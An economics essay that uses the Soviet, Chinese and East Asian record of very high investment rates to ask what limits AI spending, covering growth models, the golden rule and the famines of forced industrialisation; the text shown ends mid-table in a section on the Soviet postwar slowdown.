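# Very high national investment rates in the Soviet Union, East Asia and China, and what they suggest about limits on AI spending

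## What an investment rate measures and what could limit it

A country's investment rate is the share of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything it produces in a year) that goes into buildings, equipment, infrastructure, software and additions to inventories. The United States invests roughly a fifth of its GDP. The Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China have all invested between a third and almost half of theirs for years at a time, and economists still disagree about what those countries gained from it.

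These episodes now appear in forecasts of spending on artificial intelligence. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of American GDP, and listed precedents to show that economies had sustained comparable spending before. One was China, which had invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for two decades. The same share of American GDP would be about $11 trillion a year.

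China's 40 percent covers everything the country invested in, including apartment blocks, railways and steel mills, while AI is a single item within the American total. This limits what we can conclude from $1 trillion looking modest next to $11 trillion. The investment rate also doesn't show what Chinese households went without, or whether the last few points of investment earned anything. Judging how useful the precedent is requires a little national accounting and growth theory.

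### What the accounts count as investment

National accountants split GDP by who buys it:

Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

Y is GDP, C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, and X − M is exports minus imports. The investment rate is I divided by Y. In comparisons between countries, I is "gross capital formation", which the World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* defines as acquisitions less disposals of produced assets. Buying land does not count, because land is not produced. Buying an old office block adds nothing to the national total, because the seller's disposal cancels the buyer's acquisition. An imported machine is added in I and subtracted in M, so it raises the investment rate without raising GDP.

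American figures contain a small trap. DBnomics' *Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a copy of the official table, has one line for private investment and puts public investment in with the government's other purchases. The New York Fed's *Gross Saving and Investment as a Percent of Nominal GDP* (2025) gives both parts: 18.6 percent of GDP for private investment in the first quarter of 2025 and 3.7 percent for public, so 22.3 percent in all. Only the total belongs next to the Chinese rate, which was 40.5 percent in 2024 according to CEIC's *China Investment*. (Once I includes public investment, G shrinks to what the government consumes.)

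The same identity shows how a country finances its investment. National saving is the income that households and the government do not consume, so S = Y − C − G, and therefore I = S + (M − X). A country can invest more than it saves if it imports more than it exports and borrows the difference from abroad. The United States does this. Its national saving was only 17.2 percent of GDP in the last quarter of 2024, according to the New York Fed.

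Much of any year's investment only makes up for wear and obsolescence. CORE Econ's *Investment and saving* defines gross investment as net investment plus depreciation, and only the net part enlarges the capital stock. For the United States in 2024, DBnomics' *Gross and Net Domestic Investment by Major Type* (2025) puts depreciation at $4.80 trillion, and FRED's *Net domestic fixed investment* (2025) puts net fixed investment at $1.46 trillion. About 77% of gross fixed investment therefore only offset depreciation.

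This changes the comparison with China a good deal. In June 2026 the research institute of the consultancy McKinsey published gross and net rates of what it calls productive investment, which leaves out housing, for 2024:

| | Gross, % of GDP | Net, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | 31 | 23 |
| United States | 17 | 4 |
| European Union | 16 | 2 |

China's gross investment is almost twice as large a share of output as that of the United States, but its net investment, which subtracts depreciation, is about six times as large a share. McKinsey attributes this to emerging economies having less old infrastructure and equipment to replace. That advantage fades as the capital stock ages and more investment goes to replacing it.

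### What happens when a country doubles its rate

Robert Solow's growth model, from the 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, is still the usual way to work out what an economy gains from a higher investment rate. The model's economy makes one good from capital and labour, invests a fixed fraction s of its output and consumes the rest. Each extra unit of capital per worker adds less output than the unit before it.

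Suppose capital and output both grow at the rate g, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year. Investment then has to cover the worn-out part, dK, and also enlarge the stock by gK. So sY = (g + d)K, or

K/Y = s / (g + d)

Solow's own formula had no d because he measured output after depreciation. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, use the version above and call growth of 3 percent and depreciation of 5 percent reasonable estimates. With those values, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output ends up with capital worth 2.5 years of output (0.20 / 0.08), and one that invests 40 percent ends up with 5 years' worth.

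Calculating how capital affects living standards also requires the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, which the model assumes is one third regardless of the amount of capital. Output per worker is then proportional to the square root of K/Y, so doubling K/Y multiplies output per worker by 1.41. The table shows an economy that raises its investment rate from 20 to 40 percent overnight and keeps it there. The "old path" is where the economy would have been if the rate had stayed at 20 percent.

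| Years after the rise | K/Y | GDP growth, % | Output (old path = 100) | Consumption (old path = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 100 | 75 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 119 | 89 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 129 | 97 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 134 | 101 |
| Long run | 5.0 | 3.0 | 141 | 106 |

Consumption immediately falls by a quarter, from 80 percent of output to 60. Growth jumps from 3 percent to almost 6, then gradually returns to 3 percent, because a higher investment rate raises the level of output but not its permanent growth rate. In the end, output per worker is 41 percent higher, but consumption is only about 6 percent higher because people now consume 60 percent of output instead of 80. Consumption takes about 28 years to catch up with its old path.

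The wait feels shorter than that to the people living through it. Because the economy was already growing, total consumption returns to its starting level in under six years. A household that compares this year with last year sees steady improvement from the first year on, and it can't observe what it would have consumed on the old path.

These results depend much more on the assumed capital share than on the assumed rates of growth and depreciation. Marginal Revolution's *Depreciating Capital* (2014) cites a US depreciation rate of 4.1 percent from the Penn World Table, a standard database for comparing countries. Using that rate would make the two capital-output ratios 2.8 and 5.6 and lengthen the wait to about 32 years. The 41 percent and 6 percent figures would not change, because doubling s doubles K/Y for any given g and d.

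### Diminishing returns and the golden rule

By the end of the example, each worker has 2.8 times as much capital as on the old path but produces only 1.4 times as much. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, meaning that each added unit of capital adds less output than the one before if labour and technology do not grow along with it. Before the change, an extra $100 of capital added about $13 a year to output. Afterwards it adds less than $7, of which $5 goes on replacing what wears out.

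Solow also worked through a worse case, in which every machine needs a fixed number of workers. Once all the workers have machines, another machine adds no output, and a country that keeps investing accumulates idle equipment. Real economies lie somewhere between this case and the smoother one in the table, and where they lie matters for the history.

If a higher investment rate raises output but leaves a smaller share of it to consume, some rate in between must give the most consumption. Phelps (1961) identified that rate in *The golden rule of accumulation*. *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2006) gives the result: long-run consumption is highest when the investment rate equals capital's share of national income. The term "golden rule" refers to treating others as oneself, because every generation invests the same fraction of its income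 and leaves the next one as well placed as it was.

In the example, the golden-rule investment rate is 33 percent. An economy that kept to that rate would eventually consume 7.6 percent more than one that invested 20 percent, slightly better than the 6.1 percent gain from investing 40 percent. An equivalent form of the rule is easier to apply to real countries. At the golden-rule rate, the return on capital after depreciation equals the growth rate of output. When the economy in the example invests 20 percent, its net return is 8.3 percent, well above its growth rate of 3 percent, so more capital would raise long-run consumption. At an investment rate of 40 percent, the net return falls to 1.7 percent, which is below the growth rate.

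An economy that stays above the golden rule could invest less without making any present or future generation worse off. If the 40 percent economy cut its rate to 33 percent, consumption would rise by 11 percent immediately and would still be more than 1 percent higher after the capital stock had shrunk to its new level. Economists call this state dynamic inefficiency, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the forgone consumption as resources "left on the table". Kasa (1997), in *Does Singapore Invest Too Much?*, explains that such an economy consistently gets less back from its investment projects than it puts into them.

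Below the golden rule, raising the investment rate from 20 to 33 percent helps later generations at the expense of people alive now, and Phelps's 1961 rule leaves out that loss. For this reason, according to HET Website's *Neoclassical Optimal Growth*, Tjalling Koopmans and David Cass accepted the name "golden rule" but denied that the rule was optimal. A society that gives even a little less weight to the future than to the present should invest less than the rule prescribes. However, Phelps and Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that if people care about their descendants but expect them to save too little, a law forcing every generation to save more can leave all of them better off. The golden rule is therefore more useful as an upper limit on investment than as a target.

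The golden-rule limit rises with capital's share of income. If owners of capital receive half of national income, the limit is 50 percent, and a country investing 40 percent is still below it. The limit applies only to a rate that a country keeps up indefinitely. While it catches up, a poor country with very little capital can invest above the limit for a decade or two without waste, provided it lowers the rate afterwards.

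### Why a rising ICOR proves little

Returns on capital are hard to measure, so people often judge a country's investment quickly by its incremental capital-output ratio, or ICOR, which is the investment rate divided by the growth rate of GDP. A country that invests 40 percent of GDP and grows by 10 percent a year has an ICOR of 4. If growth drops to 5 percent and the investment rate stays the same, the ICOR rises to 8, but that alone doesn't show that half the money is now wasted.

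That does not follow. Growth may have halved because the labour force stopped expanding, or because the country had already copied the easiest foreign technology. In either case the ICOR doubles, even if this year's factories are as well chosen as last year's. Easterly (1999), in *The Ghost of Financing Gap*, makes the point with Solow's model, where the long-run ICOR is the investment rate divided by the sum of population growth and technical progress. A high ratio there can simply mean high investment and slow population growth, and most development economists would approve of both. The ICOR can also improve while an economy becomes less efficient. In Easterly's example, this happens when a tax on machinery leads firms to buy too few machines and spend too much on training workers.

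People relied on the ratio anyway. Easterly reports that in the 1990s more than 90 percent of the World Bank's country economists used some variant of a model that treats the ICOR as a fixed number. For Uganda, they combined a growth target of 7 percent with an ICOR of 3, which implied that the country had to invest 21 percent of its GDP, and argued for aid on that basis. The practice goes back to an equation that Evsey Domar published in 1946, though Domar did not believe in using it this way. According to *Beyond capital fundamentalism* (Boianovsky 2015), he thought the ICOR was more likely a passive result of saving and technical progress than a cause of growth.

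A rising ICOR is of some use as a warning. In the worked example it climbs from 6.7 to 13.3 because returns fall. A country that keeps investing 40 percent of GDP after its growth has dropped from 10 percent to 5 will also see its capital-output ratio drift from 2.7 towards 4, so its returns will eventually fall even if they were fine when the slowdown began. But the ICOR looks the same whether a country is wasting capital or has merely run out of new workers, so telling the two apart requires looking at returns directly.

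### Four different ceilings

The maximum share of its output that a society could invest depends on what limits investment, and there are at least four possible limits.

The physical limit on investment is that people have to eat. CORE Econ illustrates this with a farmer who harvests 100 units of grain, plants 40 to get the same harvest next year, and eats 60. If he planted 50 instead, he would have only 50 to eat that year, but the next harvest would be 125, and he could plant 50 and eat 75 every year from then on. If 60 is already close to the minimum he needs to survive, he can't do this, and he stays poor until a lucky harvest lets him plant more without eating less. People in rich countries consume so much more than the minimum that some other limit will almost certainly bind first.

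The economic limit is the point past which more investment is no longer worthwhile. For a whole economy in the long run, this is the golden-rule rate. A country can keep investing past this limit, whether because its government directs credit or because of the choices of private savers. Kasa recounts how Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that the return on capital can fall below the growth rate, even if nobody is forced to save, when each generation saves heavily for its own old age and cares little about what comes after. For a single kind of investment, such as data centres, the limit is the point where it earns less than other uses of the same money. It can reach that point while the economy as a whole still has far too little capital.

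Finance can also limit investment, because a country can invest only what it saves plus what foreigners will lend it. Gourinchas and Jeanne find that foreign capital seems, if anything, to flow more to the developing countries that invest and grow less. They call this the allocation puzzle, because standard theory predicts that capital will flow to countries with investment opportunities like South Korea's. South Korea invested an average of 32 percent of its GDP between 1980 and 2000, while Madagascar invested 2.8 percent. A country that wants a very high investment rate therefore has to find most of the saving at home. If households don't save enough voluntarily, the government can impose "forced saving" through taxes, compulsory contributions, rationing or inflation.

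Forced saving has a political limit, which is how much sacrifice people will accept. An old argument holds that voters will not accept much. Przeworski and Limongi (1993), in *Political Regimes and Economic Growth*, trace it to economists writing in 1959, who claimed that unions and elected governments shift resources from investment to consumption. Samuel Huntington and Jorge Dominguez later cited the Soviet Union, where consumption fell from 65 percent of national output in 1928 to 52 percent in 1937. They thought it very unlikely that a system of competing parties would have sustained such a fall.

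Przeworski and Limongi were not convinced that dictatorship solves the problem. The argument depends on a ruler who cares more about the distant future than the subjects do, and the literature they reviewed offered no good reason to expect one. They concluded that social scientists know surprisingly little about whether democracy helps or hurts growth. The argument is also mostly about poor countries, where investing more means people have less food and clothing. No one votes on whether a company in a rich country builds something with its own profits or with money that investors chose to lend it.

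If a country once reached a given investment rate, none of these limits stopped it at that time. The rate alone doesn't show whether investing that much was a good idea. Among countries whose income per person in the 2010s was between 60 and 80 percent of the American level, CORE Econ finds investment rates from 22 percent to nearly 34 percent. South Korea invested a high share of its output and Taiwan a low share, and both had grown rich quickly.

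## Forced investment and famine: the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1940 and China from 1958 to 1962

Between 1928 and 1937 the Soviet government roughly doubled the share of output that went into investment, measured at constant prices. China's government came close to doing the same in two years, between 1957 and 1959. Neither could borrow much abroad, and most people in both countries were peasants, so much of the saving had to come from villages with little to spare. In total, more than 20 million people died in the famines that accompanied these investment drives.

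By the late 1920s, the Soviet Union had some room to cut consumption, on average. *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (Harrison 2016) puts Russian income per head in 1913 at just under $1,500 in 1990 prices. That was close to the world average and well above the $400 that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. War and revolution then wrecked the economy, but output was back above its pre-war level by the late 1920s. The poorest peasants had much less room for cuts, and Russia had a long history of regional famines.

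### Machines that make machines

*National Income and Its Growth* (Feldman, 1928) gave mathematical form to the argument for holding consumption down now to have more of it later. Feldman, an economist at Gosplan, the Soviet planning commission, divided the economy into two sectors. One keeps consumption at its present level, and the other produces whatever adds to the capital stock of both sectors. Feldman assumed that capital could not move between sectors once built, since a rolling mill cannot weave cloth, and that industry could hire as many workers as it wanted.

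In the Fel'dman model, planners mainly decide how many of the new machines to send back to the sector that makes machines. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model*, a 2019 course handout, describes an economy in which each unit of capital in that sector is assumed to produce *a* units of new capital a year, and planners keep a fraction α of that output in the sector. If nothing wears out, the sector's capital grows at the rate α*a*. The remaining fraction, 1 − α, goes to factories making consumer goods, and consumption rises in proportion to their capital.

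The table below compares an economy that uses 20 percent of its new machines to make more machines with one that uses 70 percent. Both start with five times as much capital in consumer goods as in machine-making, and a = 0.25, as in the handout.

| Year | Consumption, 20% kept | Consumption, 70% kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 122 | 111 |
| 10 | 150 | 134 |
| 15 | 186 | 188 |
| 20 | 232 | 307 |

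In the first year, consumption grows by 4 percent in the first economy and 1.5 percent in the second. The second economy's annual consumption overtakes the first's in year 15, and its total consumption since the start catches up in year 20. The gap then becomes very large, because machine-making capital grows at 17.5 percent a year in the second economy and 5 percent in the first.

This trade-off is much more attractive than the one in Solow's model, where doubling the investment rate brings temporarily faster growth and, eventually, a small gain in consumption. The difference comes from assuming unlimited labour, so returns never diminish and the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. That was a tolerable approximation for a country with millions of underemployed peasants, but it would no longer hold once that surplus labour ran out.

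Feldman was more careful than his reputation suggests. If each unit of machine-making capital yields 0.485 units of output a year, his formula gives growth of 8.1 percent when the machine-making sector is a fifth the size of the consumer sector, and 16.2 percent when it is half the size. Expanding it beyond twice the size of the consumer sector adds little further growth. He thought production for its own sake made sense only temporarily, as a way to make consumption grow faster later. He ranked better use of existing equipment, for example by running several shifts, as the first way to speed up growth, and expanding machine-making as the last.

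It isn't clear that Soviet leaders followed Feldman's model. According to *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth*, a history of the Soviet planning debates, officials rejected a long-term plan built on his scheme, partly because it did not start from physical output targets. The blog Nintil cites research suggesting that Stalin wanted heavy industry for military reasons and that future consumption was secondary. Soviet practice did move toward Feldman's model, but remained far below the 70 percent in the table. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, estimates that the share of machinery and construction going back into the industries that produced them rose from 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent in the mid-1930s.

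### How high the Soviet rate went

Estimates of the Soviet investment rate in 1928 differ. Allen, citing the reconstruction by Richard Moorsteen and Raymond Powell, gives 8 percent for 1928 and over 20 percent for the mid-1930s. Abram Bergson, whose 1961 study was the standard Western source for decades, estimated about 13 percent in 1928 and 26 percent in 1937, at 1937 prices. Hunter reworked the planners' own tables at 1926/27 prices in a 1973 paper, *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan*. In the reworked tables, fixed investment was 14 percent of final demand in 1927/28 and was supposed to reach 26 percent five years later. With inventories included, the figures are 16 and 32 percent.

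Part of the disagreement is about coverage, and a lot of it is about prices. Suppose a country makes 100 shirts and 10 machines in the first year, and 120 shirts and 60 machines ten years later. Over that decade, mass production cuts the price of a machine from three shirts to one. At the early prices, machines rise from 23 percent of output to 60 percent, and output grows by 131 percent. At the later prices, machines rise from 9 percent to 33 percent, and output grows by 64 percent. Both calculations are correct. If we value each year at its own prices, the machine share rises only from 23 to 33 percent, although the country is making six times as many machines.

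Something very similar happened in the Soviet Union. Bergson estimated growth between 1928 and 1937 at nearly 12 percent a year in 1928 prices and about half that in 1937 prices. In 1937 prices, he put consumption, including education and health care, at around 85 percent of output in 1928. Ofer, in *Soviet Economic Growth*, puts it at 73 percent in current prices, which leaves 27 percent for investment, defence and administration. If defence and administration took 3 or 4 percent of output, investment was already above 20 percent in 1928, at that year's prices.

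Investment rates for the United States and present-day China are usually measured at current prices. On that basis, the Soviet rate may have risen by only a few percentage points in the 1930s, to a level that is unremarkable today. The doubling reflects growth in the physical quantity of machines and buildings, which rose far faster than anything else. Whether the Soviet 1930s show that a society can double its investment share in a decade therefore depends on which measure is used.

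The high investment rate did not last until the war either. In Bergson's figures, investment was back down to about 19 percent of output by 1940, as the government switched factories to making weapons. Harrison finds that war preparations at the end of the 1930s took resources from both investment and consumption while national output stagnated.

### A plan that did not add up

The first Five-Year Plan, which a party conference approved in the spring of 1929, was supposed to require little sacrifice. Fixed investment would rise 3.5-fold by 1933 and industrial output almost threefold, while household consumption would still grow by 43 percent. The planners had repeatedly raised these targets. *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth* reports that Gosplan's first draft had industrial output increasing by 68 to 87 percent over five years. The industry ministry's drafts after December 1927 raised the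 increase to 108 percent, then 122, 140 and 168.

Hunter asked whether the economy could have met all the targets together if everything had gone as the planners hoped, with no collectivisation and no world depression. He divided the economy into six sectors and used linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of activities within a set of limits. In his model, a sector's output each year depends on the capital it has at the start of the year, and new capital takes time to build. He worked out from the planners' project lists that, for a factory to produce more in 1932, builders had to do 8 percent of the work in 1928, 16 percent in 1929, 41 percent in 1930 and 35 percent in 1931.

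No solution existed. The full set of targets was out of reach in five years, and also in six, seven or eight.

Hunter then relaxed the targets one at a time. If the country had to reach the planned capital stock in five years and households consumed whatever was left, consumption would have dropped from 21.2 billion roubles to 15.7 billion in 1929, a fall of 26 percent. It would have been only 16.8 billion in 1932 before jumping to the target in the final year. With eight years to build the same capital, consumption per head would hardly have fallen. In another version, he held consumption per head constant and maximized capital, but the model still had no solution until he cut consumption by about 9 percent. After that cut, the modelled economy could build 150 billion roubles of capital by the start of 1936, compared with the plan's 88.5 billion for 1933.

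These results are probably too pessimistic about construction. Davies and Wheatcroft, in *Further Thoughts on the First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, point out that Hunter ignored the planned fall in construction costs. He also applied the building times of new factories to all investment, including extensions of old ones, which go faster. They think the plan was more consistent than he made it look. But it required output per industrial worker to rise by 110 percent and grain yields by 25 percent, and the planners had chosen such unrealistic figures because the investment targets required them. Hunter's results are also probably too optimistic about how easily resources could be moved. His model let them move freely within each of its six sectors, and he thought a model with more sectors would have shown the plan to be even less feasible.

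The table uses Hunter's data to compare the plan with what happened. The two figures for industry are the American economist Warren Nutter's estimate and the official Soviet claim.

| 1933 output, 1928 = 100 | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 155 | 82 |
| Industry | 236 | 149 or 213 |
| Construction | 353 | 155 |
| Transport | 183 | 222 |

Transport beat its target for bad reasons, since millions of people were on the move and freight piled up on the railways. Most large construction projects were still unfinished when the government declared the plan complete at the end of 1932. Harrison finds that four-fifths of the growth in national income between 1913 and 1940 came in the four years from 1934 to 1937, after the most violent restructuring had ended.

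### How the state took the grain

Industrial workers depended on food grown by peasants, who in the late 1920s were selling less of it to the state than the government wanted. Harrison attributes this to the investment drive, because factories were producing for other factories and there was little in the shops for peasants to buy with the money from grain sales.

In 1928 officials in the Urals and Siberia began seizing grain instead of buying it, and a law of 1929 extended compulsory deliveries to the whole country. In 1930 the state set out to destroy the kulaks, the better-off peasants, and eventually resettled or imprisoned two million people. It also pushed households into collective farms, which included half of all family farms for a time in early 1930 and 90 percent by 1936.

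Before collectivisation, a family decided how much of its harvest to keep and sold the rest. On a collective farm, the state took its delivery first and the members divided what remained. Hunter notes that in the towns, shortages forced the government to ration food and other consumer goods.

The policy was catastrophic for agriculture. Hungry peasants ate the animal feed and then the animals, and the loss of horses disrupted ploughing and harvesting. By 1933 the official index of livestock products had fallen to 44 percent of its 1928 level. When bad weather hit the 1932 harvest, the leadership kept pressing for the grain quotas. The famine that followed, which the government never acknowledged, killed around six million people by Harrison's figure.

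The Soviet Union may not have had much less food than usual during the famine. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen estimates that 2,022 calories a day were available per person in 1932, against 2,030 in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that people starved because of how the government distributed the food. According to Nintil, the economist Michael Ellman objected in a review of the book that Allen's calorie figures differ from more accepted ones without explanation. The comparison is therefore limited evidence, but the order in which claims on the harvest were met also supports Allen's conclusion.

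Harrison concludes that collectivisation did little or nothing to cover the immediate costs of industrialisation, contrary to the simple account in which Stalin took resources from the peasants and invested them in industry. Food prices on the legal free markets rose thirtyfold during the first Five-Year Plan, so peasants who still had something to sell there did well, and agriculture's terms of trade with industry improved. The state also had to build tractors to replace the horses that had died.

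Allen defends part of the old view. The state bought grain cheaply, sold food at much higher retail prices and kept the difference as a turnover tax, which financed investment. Without that tax the peasants' terms of trade would have improved much more. I find no contradiction between the two positions, because the state collected a large sum from food and destroyed a great deal of farm capital in the process.

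### Whether people consumed more

Most Western economists long believed that Soviet citizens gained nothing materially in the 1930s. Bergson found that household consumption per head fell slightly. Ofer, in a survey from the 1980s, agreed that it fell between 1928 and 1940 and attributed the whole gain in total consumption per head to schools and health care. Harrison wrote in a later survey that consumption barely increased between 1913 and 1940. His figures imply that household consumption per head was roughly unchanged, because output per person rose by half while the household share of spending fell from four-fifths to just over half.

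Allen (1998), in *Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928-1940*, disagrees. He calculates that consumption per head rose by 27 percent between 1928 and 1937, and that all the gains went to townspeople and people who moved to the towns.

The two sides measure consumption differently. Bergson divided consumer spending by a price index. Such an index is very hard to build for a country where the same loaf had one price in a state shop with bare shelves and another at a farmers' market. If the index is too high, the estimate of real consumption is too low. Allen avoided the problem by adding up the physical output of farms and factories, using data that Bergson did not have. A 1992 reconstruction by Hunter and Janusz Szyrmer used a similar method and also found a rise of about a quarter.

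The choice of base year also affects measured consumption growth. Food became much more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and its supply grew more slowly. Valuing both years at 1937 prices therefore gives food more weight and makes consumption growth look smaller.

Allen's method also has a weakness, because it treats output as consumption even if nobody consumes it. Ellman, in a review that Nintil quotes at length, argues that state shops were less efficient than the private traders they replaced and that more food rotted on the way. He adds that the harvest figures for the late 1930s are probably exaggerated, and that secret police reports from early 1937 describe malnutrition and deaths from hunger. Ending the comparison in 1937 also favors Allen's case, since that year had an excellent harvest and came before the worst of the rearmament.

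Allen accepts that real wages fell in most urban occupations, but his figure for average consumption can still rise because so many people moved from villages to towns. Suppose 80 percent of people live in villages and consume 100 units each, while townspeople consume 200, for an average of 120. Later only 65 percent live in villages, where they consume 95, and townspeople consume 185. Both groups are worse off, but the average has risen to 126.5. Although peasants who moved to factories really did consume more, the rise in the average poorly describes what happened to people who stayed where they were.

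More people were also working, and Ofer finds that household consumption per worker fell substantially, so part of any gain per head came from extra labour. An average over the 1937 population leaves out everyone who died in 1933. Allen's estimate is probably a better measure than Bergson's of the goods available in a good year, but it gives little reason to think that most peasants were better off.

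### Growth without collectivisation

Allen, who does not defend collectivisation, built a model of the Soviet economy and ran it from 1928 to 1939 under different policies. He varied how industry hired workers and the share of machinery and construction output that went back into those industries, which is Feldman's α. Under a hard budget constraint, a firm hires until another worker would add less than the wage. Under a soft one, the state gives firms output targets and the credit to meet them, so they hire workers a profit-seeking firm would not. The table shows the results from Allen's summary of the work, with growth rates calculated from his GDP figures.

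| Policy | GDP in 1939, billion 1937 roubles | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% reinvested, hard budgets, free farm trade | 240.6 | 1.7 |
| 23% reinvested, hard budgets, free farm trade | 290.3 | 3.4 |
| 23% reinvested, soft budgets, free farm trade | 348.3 | 5.1 |
| 23% reinvested, soft budgets, collectivisation | 364.6 | 5.6 |
| Actual | 344.9 | 5.0 |

In simulations of the Soviet economy, investing in heavy industry raises 1939 GDP by 21 percent, and soft budgets add another 20 percent. Collectivisation adds 5 percent, mainly by driving people off the land and into factories, but lowers consumption per head. Even the 5 percent is doubtful, because the simulation with collectivisation overestimates actual 1939 GDP by almost 6 percent.

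In a 2004 review that Nintil reprints, Harrison argues that the combination of free farm trade and soft budgets had already failed in the late 1920s. As budgets softened, factories took the goods that peasants wanted, and peasants cut their grain sales. Raising the price of grain did not help, because peasants could then buy the few available goods by selling even less grain. On this view, Stalin had to give up either the industrial drive or the free market in food. Hunter's results suggest a third option, a slower drive that left more cloth and tools for the villages.

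*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski, 2013) fits a two-sector growth model to Russian data for 1885 to 1913 and Soviet data for 1928 to 1940. For each period, it measures productivity and the barriers that kept workers and capital from moving to where they would produce more. It then projects the tsarist values forward and compares Stalin's policies with that projection. The policies caused a loss equivalent to 24 percent of consumption between 1928 and 1940. After 1940 they brought a gain of 16 percent, because by then fewer barriers kept workers from moving into industry. Over a lifetime, someone born in 1928 is 1 percent worse off, not counting the repression.

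The loss in the 1930s is based on data, while the later gain is a projection that leaves out the war and assumes that tsarist barriers would have lasted indefinitely. Allen would dispute the comparison because he thinks tsarist growth depended on a wheat boom that was already over. But neither study finds that the violence in the countryside produced much growth.

### China's Great Leap

China's Communist government had copied Soviet planning in the early 1950s, and in 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward to speed up industrialization. China was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been in 1928, and investment rose much faster there.

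The usual series for these years is the official "accumulation rate", the share of national income that went into additional fixed capital and inventories. It excludes depreciation, and its measure of national income leaves out most services, so its level is not directly comparable with a gross investment rate. The table shows it alongside the official grain figures.

| Year | Accumulation rate, % | Grain harvest, million tons | State procurement, % of harvest |
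|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 24.9 | 195 | 25 |
| 1958 | 33.9 | 200 | 29 |
| 1959 | 43.8 | 170 | 40 |
| 1960 | 39.6 | 144 | 36 |
| 1961 | 19.2 | 148 | 27 |
| 1962 | 10.4 | 160 | 24 |

The rate rose by 19 percentage points in two years and then fell by 33 in three. Gross investment was down to 15.4 percent of GDP in 1962.

Several mistakes made one another worse. In 1958 the government merged the collective farms into huge communes. Expecting harvests to soar, it moved workers to factories, building sites and backyard steel furnaces, and the farm labour force shrank by about 38 million in a single year. Local officials, under pressure to show results, wildly exaggerated their harvests. The government announced 375 million tons of grain for 1958, almost twice the real figure, and then set its procurement by what it thought the farms could spare. In 1959 the harvest fell by 30 million tons, but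 the state took more grain than the year before. That left the countryside with about 103 million tons before any resales to villages, compared with 147 million in 1957. Meanwhile, China kept exporting grain.

Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, estimate that moving labour and other resources out of farming caused a third of the collapse in grain output, and that excessive procurement caused another 28 percent. Bad weather explains a smaller part. Procurement made the crisis self-reinforcing because underfed peasants could not work as hard the following season, so the grain that officials took in 1959 reduced the harvest of 1960.

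*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the number of rural deaths from the famine at between 16.5 million and 45 million. It finds that places that grew more food per person had higher death rates during the famine, although they have lower ones in normal years. The countryside as a whole had kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if everyone had received an equal share.

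Meng, Qian and Yared conclude that inflexible grain quotas account for a substantial part of the deaths, though not all of them. Officials fixed the quotas in advance from expected production and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose people need 195 kilos of grain a year to survive and the state plans to leave them 230. One region expects a harvest of 280 kilos per person and owes 50. Another expects 380 and owes 150. If both harvests come in 10 percent low and the quotas don't change, the first region keeps 202 kilos per person and the second only 192. People in the more productive region starve, even though the average of 197 kilos is enough to live on.

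From late 1960, the Chinese government cut investment, began importing grain and sent about 20 million people from the towns back to the villages.

### Level, speed or political system

A high investment rate does not by itself explain much about the famines. Soviet investment in the mid-1930s was around a quarter of output, a rate many countries have since sustained without famine. A closer comparison is China in the 1970s, when the accumulation rate was again above 30 percent for most of the decade, under the same party and for much of that time under Mao, without a second famine. The rate matters more in a poor country, where a given cut in consumption brings people closer to starvation. But in Hunter's model, even the Soviet economy could have built more capital than Stalin's plan required, with a few extra years and a 9 percent cut in consumption.

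The speed of the increase in investment explains the fall in farm output much better than the level of investment does. Both governments wanted steel and machinery before agriculture could support the workers who made them. They expected collective farming to raise output enough to fill the gap, and took labour and grain from the villages before checking whether it had. A slower increase would have given planners one or two harvests to discover their mistake.

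The political systems of both countries seem to have been decisive in turning a fall in farm output into millions of deaths. Officials took the state's share first and kept collecting it after the harvest had failed. People who might have warned them had good reason to keep quiet, because Soviet prosecutors put sceptical planners on trial as saboteurs, and Chinese officials who reported harvests honestly risked punishment for lacking faith.

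Both drives ran into a physical limit, the supply of food. Unrest should have stopped them earlier, and it did have some effect in Soviet towns. Harrison describes how the security police sampled the mood of workers in large factories and government offices, and how Stalin sent extra supplies when they were discontented, but nobody did the same for the collective farms.

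## The Soviet slowdown from 1950 to 1991

After Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet Union kept investing heavily for almost four more decades, this time without famine. Consumption per head rose for most of that period. But economic growth fell from almost 6 percent a year in the 1950s to 2 percent in the early 1980s, although the country was investing at least as large a share of its output as before. Western economists never fully agreed on why growth slowed.

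### How much the Soviet Union invested

The table gives shares of gross national product (GNP, which for the Soviet Union was almost the same as GDP) from Ofer's survey. A dash means the survey gives no separate figure. The last defence figure is for the early 1980s.

| | Fixed investment, current prices, % | Fixed investment, 1970 prices, % | Consumption, % | Defence, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | – | 14 | 64 | – |
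| About 1960 | 27–29 | – | – | under 10 |
| 1970 | 27–29 | – | – | 13 |
| 1980 | 27–29 | 33 | 55 | 15–17 |

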